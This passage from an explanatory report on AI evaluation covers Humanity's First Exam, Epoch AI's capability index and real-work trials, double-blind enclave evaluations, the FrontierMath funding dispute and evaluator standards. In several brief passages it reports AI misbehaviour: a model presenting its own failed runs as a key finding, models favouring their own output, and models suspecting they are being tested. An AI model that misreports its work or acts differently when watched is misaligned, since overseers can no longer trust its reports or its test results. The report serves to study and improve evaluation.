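| Mathematics and step-by-step rules | 55.1% | 97.5% | 57.2% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Position and space | 67.9% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 83.7% | 90.2% |

Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort raised family pass^4 by 28.5 points on following constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. A model that misperceives a picture may reason for longer from the wrong description. Gains on vision tasks were small on average but varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 20 points, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost about 14.

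For GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning removed almost all of the variation between runs without making more questions solvable. Its pass@4 is 97.9% at both settings, while its pass^4 rises from 90.7% to 97.5%. This took an average of only 204 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 14. Gemini 4 Neon used more than twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest but gained nothing overall. A developer who wants steadier answers therefore has to test whether more reasoning helps the particular model and task.

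### What people can do

Four people attempted each seed once, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and none attempted the variants. Kelly and colleagues therefore did not measure human consistency.

People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds kept in the exam. That figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time. The twelve best models all beat 90.8% on single attempts. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each prompt, they would get all four prompts in a family right 68% of the time, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% for 16 answers.

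The exam therefore shows that leading models fail some questions that most people can answer, but not that people are more reliable. People might do better if they had a reason to check their work, since most of their errors were slips. On one seed, three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Asking someone the same question six times would mostly test their memory, but researchers could have people solve whole families and count how often they get all four prompts in a family right.

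People and models also struggle with different things. On the candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step rules (76%), while models showed the reverse order on the final seeds. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 narrower skills. Selecting prompts that models fail may have exaggerated this contrast. If it holds more widely, people and models are well placed to catch each other's mistakes, such as models' counting errors and people's slips in logic.

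### A Google test with OpenAI in the lead

OpenAI's models hold first, second and fourth place on a test that Google employees designed and ran. By 28 November, according to Faisal, the live leaderboard had the same order as the launch report. The ranking is good evidence that Google DeepMind did not rig the exam in its own favour, but the exam's design could still have affected the order in less obvious ways.

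The choice of models used to select prompts may have helped OpenAI. Google and Anthropic each had two of the five models used to select seeds and three of the seven used to select variants, while OpenAI had only GPT-5.5. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam contains more prompts that Gemini and Claude models tend to fail. The effect may be small, particularly if the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed most of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues could check by ranking the models only on prompts that GPT-5.5 had failed.

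Google's models could also have benefited because Gemini generated many of the images and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer. Non-Google models did best on the prompts with images, so the generated pictures gave Gemini no obvious advantage. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that only about 3% might have been right. But it did not review the answers Gemini had accepted, so this check can't show whether Gemini graded any company's models too leniently.

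Google DeepMind also holds the 432 private prompts and their answers. There is no sign that it has used them to improve Gemini, but outsiders could not tell if it had. The current ranking is more believable because rivals' models lead it. A future ranking led by Gemini would need stronger outside checks.

Google DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The prizes are worth $50,000 and are paid in Kaggle merchandise instead of cash (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. This will keep the exam difficult, but each new version will consist of questions chosen because models failed them. Scores could therefore stay flat from one version to the next even if models became much more reliable in everyday use. A fixed set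 of ordinary questions, chosen without looking at any model's answers, would show that progress.

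## Epoch AI: a capability index checked against real work

Each of the platforms so far uses its own scale, so readers can't tell whether 92% on Humanity's First Exam is better than 67 points on AA-Omniscience. Epoch AI, a research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, collects results from dozens of benchmarks and puts them on a common scale. In autumn 2026 it also gave leading models tasks from its own employees' work and graded the results by the standard it applies to people.

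### What Epoch runs and what it collects

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines results from tests its staff run with scores others publish. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks currently used in its index, counting old and new versions of a test separately.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles |
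| Outside leaderboards | 32 | Humanity's Last Exam, Remote Labor Index |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, HellaSwag |

Epoch documents its settings, keeps them consistent across models and repeats most tests. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on it. Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but it often can't tell which ones matter because testers don't always publish their prompts.

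Anyone can open the log of an Epoch run and read every exchange with the model, along with the grade for each answer. The logs help explain odd results. Yi-34B-Chat, for example, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, because it did not write its answers in the required form. Visitors first have to solve a puzzle that keeps out the programs that gather training text. Epoch withholds the logs for one mathematics benchmark over copyright, and for FrontierMath, its own set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows only ten public questions. (The next section takes up FrontierMath's funding.)

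The logs cover repeated runs, so an outsider could use them to calculate pass^k, although Epoch's main chart shows only averages and standard errors. Epoch knows much less about the scores it collects from elsewhere. It also reviews the quality of benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had newly rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that four others had published too little for a verdict.

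### One scale for every benchmark

Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. HELM's team had filled such gaps by running the missing tests. The paper instead uses the models that benchmarks have in common to estimate how all the models compare, and Epoch based its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this method.

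The index uses the logistic curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. As before, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

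| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own level, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The zero point is arbitrary, as with the simpler curve. The size of a point is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The other models get an estimate with a 90% interval. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

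Epoch adjusts some scores before fitting the index. To correct for guessing on a four-option test, it converts a score of 25% to zero and 40% to 20%. It also corrects for faulty problems. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers. The adjustment assumes that models earn nothing on those problems, so a perfect model would score 57%, and a raw score of 40% on those tiers counts as 70%.

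Epoch also takes each model's highest score across reasoning settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The index can therefore greatly overstate how well a model performs on a cheaper setting, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the audit benchmark suggest.

### Two models with one benchmark in common

Suppose an older model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a newer model has scores on the medium one and a hard one. All three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the older model's capability is set at 130.

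| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 50% | – |
| Newer model | – | 88% | 27% |

The older model scores 50% on the medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 88% means that a model is 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty, so the easy benchmark is at 110 and the newer model is at 150. A score of 27% means that a model is 10 points below the difficulty, so the hard benchmark is at 160. According to the formula, the older model should score about 5% on the hard benchmark, and the newer model about 98% on the easy one.

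The comparison between the models depends entirely on the medium benchmark. If contamination raised the newer model's score there from 73% to 88%, its estimated capability should be 140 instead of 150. The hard benchmark's difficulty would then be 150, and the older model's expected score on it would be 12%. One inflated score therefore affects the estimates for other models and tests. The slope matters just as much. With a slope of 0.2 on the medium benchmark, the newer model would lead by 10 points instead of 20. Epoch can't estimate the slope from two models, so it needs many others that have taken several of the same tests. It includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%.

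That rule excludes models that have only extreme scores, which are weak evidence of capability. With a slope of 0.1, moving from 1% to 3% on a benchmark corresponds to 11 index points, whereas moving from 49% to 51% corresponds to less than one. Ho and colleagues suspect that a related problem made their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks too high, because almost every model scored near zero on them.

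### How much of the picture one number captures

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't describe everything a model can do, but they chose it as the simplest method to try, and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests more than text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

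ADeLe would describe such differences with a profile of 18 abilities. Epoch addresses them with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and re-estimates each model's capability using only the scores in that field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. A six-point gap like Astra's can matter a good deal. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 167, a model at 170 should score 65% and a model at 164 only 35%.

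These separate figures are rough, since Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* requires only two benchmarks in a field. They also can't show whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch scales each field to rise at the same overall pace. Scores on the main index also change as new results come in. Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, two points above Lee's figure.

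Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how far one dimension explains models' benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what is left. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second gave high weights to agent tasks and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This second sum was only borderline significant, and the remaining sums looked like noise.

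One number explains half the variation, which is a lot, but the other half remains unexplained. The analysis may also overstate how similar the benchmarks are, because it filled in a model's missing scores using those of the five most similar models.

A simpler check gives a similar result. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within the same field and 0.68 across fields). The group notes that the correlation depends heavily on how many years of models are included. Almost any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so benchmarks that cover many years agree easily. A company choosing between two models released this month should expect less agreement.

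Scores on different benchmarks rise together, and the reason matters to anyone whose task no benchmark covers. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, in which case a model with a high index will probably do well on the new task too. Or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, in which case a model may be poor at anything its developer neglected. Epoch slightly favours the second explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though that training could still help with other tasks.

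### Handing over Epoch's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on the method behind the index, tested AI agents on tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. In his article for Epoch AI, he argued that benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks and that more people should test AI on their ordinary tasks.

Epoch then turned the idea into a regular series. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a rubric of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A model's score is the share of those points it meets, and only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task.

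*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reported results for six models, again on real Epoch tasks graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center.

| | Claude Fable | GPT Astra |
|---|---|---|
| October (versions 5.1 and 6) | 65% | 65% |
| November (versions 5.2 and 6.2) | 82% | 65% |

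The two November models roughly tie on the index, so a manager who relied on it would have expected similar work from both. Both also scored several index points higher than the October versions. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's work improved by 17 points between them, while GPT Astra's did not improve.

A model that scores 82% may have done less than 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that models may be meeting the easier points, such as suggesting promising research directions, and missing the harder ones, such as turning them into experiments someone could run. One missed point can also spoil a whole piece of work, as happened with many spreadsheets in the audit benchmark.

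Models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

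The problems in November were similar. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which fits Arena's finding that AI judges favour their own answers. This preference makes the other problems harder to fix, because an agent that can't tell which of two drafts is better gains little from reviewing its own work.

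### How far to trust the result

The study's main strength is that its graders know the work. Someone who had never planned such an experiment, or an AI judge, might have accepted GPT-6 Astra's "finding" about its failed runs. But staff may also mark down work that another organisation would use, especially over house style. People judging whether AI can replace them also have some reason to be strict. Outside researchers could test for this by grading the same work without knowing who or what had produced it.

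Chance is another concern with so few tasks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 11 tasks, the number in October, the 95% confidence interval on the average gap would extend about 13 points either way. A 17-point lead would then be more than luck, but a 10-point lead might not be. Failing all 11 tasks is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that could complete 24% of such tasks would still fail 11 in a row about one time in twenty.

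Epoch's choice of tasks makes it more likely that every model fails every task. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Had they kept it, at least one model would probably have passed a task. Selecting tasks this way can hide progress, as with Humanity's First Exam. Epoch could avoid this by keeping solved tasks in the count.

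Other tests of paid work give different results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in either Epoch round, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. So current models can probably finish some professional jobs to an acceptable standard, even if they can't finish any of Epoch's remaining tasks.

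The leading models also rank in a different order on GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading, though they call it bad at software engineering. Their employer, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, chose fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable. Claude Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch is therefore good evidence about research and data work like Epoch's, but a law firm should not rely on it.

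### Good output and useful effects

Even a perfect score on Epoch's tasks would reflect only what a model produces. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) argues that benchmarks address "first-order" questions, such as whether an output is accurate. Whether an AI assistant improves an office's work, or changes how its staff behave, is a "second-order" question. The answer depends on how people use and interpret the output, and the paper calls the failure to account for this arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking. For example, an accurate assistant could still do harm if its users stopped checking its answers and missed the few that were wrong.

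They recommend field testing, which studies regular use in realistic settings, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They also want evaluators to work out with the people affected what the system should achieve and what would have happened without it. Their position paper doesn't test whether these methods predict real effects better than benchmarks do. Epoch's results give their position some support, though, because two models with about the same index differed clearly on realistic tasks.

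Field studies, however, are slow and hard to repeat. The models Epoch ranked highest in October had successors within about a month, so by the time a year-long study of an office was finished, few people would still use the models it covered. Researchers also cannot return the office to its earlier state and try a different model. Schwartz and colleagues concede part of this, listing reproducibility as a problem for both machine learning and the social sciences and acknowledging that the need to test at scale pushed the field towards fixed datasets.

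The reply is convincing about ranking new models, where speed matters. It is a much weaker reason to skip field studies, because quick tests on a model alone cannot show whether its users stop checking its work. Many findings about how people behave may also still hold after the model they used is replaced.

A design from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, falls between the two. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

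The pilot covers a single task and compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone. But it does measure people working with AI, and METR can repeat it with each new model because the task stays the same. METR would need new participants each time, since anyone who has done the task already knows which changes work.

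## Keeping test questions secret: double-blind evaluation

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions has the same advantage as someone who repeats METR's research task, so many evaluators keep their questions secret. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because users of a private benchmark can't check the questions and have to trust whoever wrote them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible by default, partly so that others can repeat the tests. It makes an exception for sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. Publishing such questions could help attackers and contaminate training data.

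### Private questions and private models

A private question may stop being private the first time someone tests a model on it. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an API, which sends their prompts to the company's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompts arrive there as plain text. The company can promise not to store them, but a forgotten log could still accidentally end up in its training data.

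SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, keeps some tasks that it never shares with outside organisations and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tasks, and it reports only summary scores, so developers can't tell which tasks to work on. It also puts a distinctive string of characters in its files to make leaked copies easier to find. These measures limit the damage from a leak and help detect one, but they can't rule one out.

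An evaluator could avoid the API by running the model on its own computers. This is easy with an open-weight model, but companies rarely share the weights of closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model) because rivals could copy them. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

### The August 2026 pilot

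Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its family, which had been generally available for over a year.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test. Its prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class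 AI model*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes the role of its PySyft software in coordinating both tests.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.

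An outsider also needs to know what the enclave will do with the data. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs these fingerprints in an attestation report. Evaluators can compare them with the fingerprints of software they have inspected and send their prompts only if the two sets match.

This protects a customer from the company that owns the computers, but a double-blind test must also protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Both can read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which person is richer and deletes the numbers. Once the attestation report shows that the enclave is running exactly this program, each can safely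 enter their wealth.

Google and its evaluators have a harder problem because their programs contain secrets too. Google doesn't want to show how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades. In the full design, each side can black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that can't send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code without reading all of it.

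The procedure has seven steps:

1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares prompts and any grading code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the attestation report and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model or the benchmark for practice.
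5. Both sides upload their real files in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's partly hidden code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

In the first test, AVERI alone could decrypt Gemini's answers, and its staff graded them. The table shows who could see what.

| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
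| Prompts and answers | No | Yes | No |
| Results | Confidential report | Yes | No |

AVERI's report to Google described the results in words and gave a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a score, so the pilot gives the public no new information about Gemini's safety. It is still evidence that two organisations can run such a test with real secrets.

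Using real secrets was the main advance over a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute. As *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains, that trial used the old model GPT-2 and a biology dataset, both already public, so a leak would have done no harm.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's earlier tests of its chips. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment for its work. If the prompts stay secret, evaluators can reuse them on the next model instead of writing new ones.

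### What the parties still had to trust

Unlike the full design, the pilot left some of Google's hidden code unchecked. The tool can check that code only if it consists of open-source components, and rewriting Gemini's software that way would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted that the unchecked code could, in principle, have copied the prompts out of the enclave.

AVERI also had to rely on Google to sign and verify the attestation report. AVERI couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from the public source code to confirm the fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. And everyone had to trust the chip makers to keep their keys safe.

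Enclave security assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against a customer. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the company being tested. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would give evaluators more assurance, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with Gemini's weights. The pilot still protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API would, because a leak would probably have required deliberate effort.

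The attestation report also does not prove that customers use the model being evaluated. A company could upload a more cautious version, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. An evaluator could look for this by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

The method also has to work for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of encrypted machines next. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and keeping the questions secret does not prevent this.

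Critics can't find mistakes in hidden questions, and even careful benchmarks such as FrontierMath have contained many errors. Evaluators could let independent specialists review the questions in confidence, or publish each batch once they stop using it.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

An enclave can't keep questions secret from a developer whose contract gives it access to them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept most of its problems unpublished. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25% on the benchmark. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

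In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many contributors hadn't known about the connection. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset, and that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until around o3's launch. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, but not which one. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

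Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see every problem and solution except the solutions to a separate set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the test in-house whenever it liked.

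OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it said it had not used them to guide o3's development. Some commenters wanted the agreement in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept to it.

A developer can also benefit from the questions without training on them. *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could use them to check a reward model, which scores the steps in a solution and helps to train the main model. Or a company could test many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest, even if it was only lucky, as with private testing on Arena. If ten equally good versions each had an independent 25% chance of solving any of 300 problems, the highest score would average about 29%. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, but a promise not to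 train on the questions wouldn't prevent it.

The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant to allow an independent check. Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that this set already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI couldn't yet vouch for the 25% score, though Glazer personally believed it. Fifty problems are enough to expose a model that has memorized many solutions, but too few to detect a four-point gain, because the 95% confidence interval around a score of 25% extends about 12 points either way.

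Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about any company's funding and access to the data before they start work, and to announce both publicly. It also contacted existing contributors individually. These changes address the clearest fault, the lack of disclosure, but do not settle who else would pay for such a benchmark. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and one commenter estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million.

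### When private questions measure something else

A private test set may also reward different abilities from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences in a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of users. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator over 40 simulated months, and fixed rules made them in a second set of runs.

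Each simulated model has a level for each of six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these levels, plus some noise. Developers can't see the exact weights, but they estimate them from their models' scores and invest accordingly. Users choose models partly by score, but their satisfaction depends on how well the models perform in the abilities they need. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it best matches.

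When the evaluator made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten runs with language models.

This happens because the private questions in the simulation weight the abilities slightly differently. An example is a model that is better at reasoning, tested on an invented version of the clinical benchmark that mainly tests knowledge.

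| | Weight on knowledge (model's level: 50) | Weight on reasoning (model's level: 80) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 65% | 35% | 60.5 |
| Private questions | 45% | 55% | 66.5 |

If doctors' satisfaction with the model is 55, the gap between its score and their satisfaction grows from 5.5 to 11.5 points, although the model hasn't changed. The private questions give more credit for reasoning, which the developers have improved because most benchmarks reward it. On a benchmark that mainly tests reasoning, the same kind of shift moves credit towards weaker abilities, so the score falls, usually closer to users' satisfaction.

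To test this explanation, Dave and colleagues ran a version in which the private questions had the same weights as the public ones. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in some runs and narrowed in others.

They call the simulation a source of hypotheses because they chose its main inputs themselves, including the benchmarks' weights and users' needs, and did not test whether real private questions differ in this way. Some results depend on those choices. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the initial set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. Measuring satisfaction only among users who care most about safety reversed the result on four of the 13 benchmarks.

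The simulation also can't show how well secrecy prevents memorization, because it combines contamination with other differences between public and private questions in a single number. Once the weights differ, most of the result follows from arithmetic. The developers' behaviour still matters because their investment makes the models' abilities uneven.

Evaluators can test the hypothesis on real benchmarks by checking whether a benchmark's public and private questions require the same abilities. Artificial Analysis ran a similar check on AA-Omniscience and found that models' scores on the public and private sets were almost perfectly correlated. Evaluators could also use ADeLe's demand ratings to publish a summary of what their private questions require without revealing the questions.

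### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Outsiders who can't see the questions need other reasons to trust the people who hold them. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio, AVERI and Princeton's HAL team, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. It covers evaluators' access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal for conflicts of interest. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

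SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies it:

- **Access.** It tests versions as close as possible to the one the company will release, and asks for versions without safety filters too. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
- **Pay.** It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses whether it was paid.
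- **Control.** Developers can see a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

The rule on pay still leaves room for influence, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting its customer. AVERI goes further and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. But it accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind, so it isn't wholly independent of the companies it tests.

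Access is harder to secure because evaluators can't compel a company to grant it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Disputes have already begun over what those evaluators may publish.

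Laws could strengthen evaluators' position. California passed a law that month that lets evaluators earn official recognition by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year. A company that chooses its own auditor may still favour a lenient one. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

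## Every Eval Ever: a shared record of results

Audits and access rules help little if readers can't tell what a published score describes. In 2023, LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, had scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model and the questions were the same, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone why they differed. Every Eval Ever, a public database that opened in February 2026, stores scores with the details that could explain such a gap.

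### Three ways to mark the same exam

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the harnesses. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran LLaMA and several other models through three programs that all score MMLU. The prompts differ slightly, but the larger difference is in how each program decides what the model answered:

- The benchmark's original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the likeliest.
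- HELM has the model write its answer and checks it against the correct letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

Suppose the right answer is B, but the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", with B second. The original code marks the model right because it compares only the four answer letters, while HELM marks it wrong. The third program could mark it either way because its result also depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording of each answer.

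| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B is first in the last column and third in the other two. The LM Evaluation Harness lowered the strong models' scores and raised GPT-NeoX's, so adding a fixed number of points would not make the columns comparable. The harness's contributors later changed it to match the original code.

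Rerunning every model the same way avoids the problem. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models on the whole exam, using the same five worked examples per subject, and compared the results with the developers' own figures. But most published scores will never be checked this way, so readers depend on what the original testers wrote down.

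### A record, filled in

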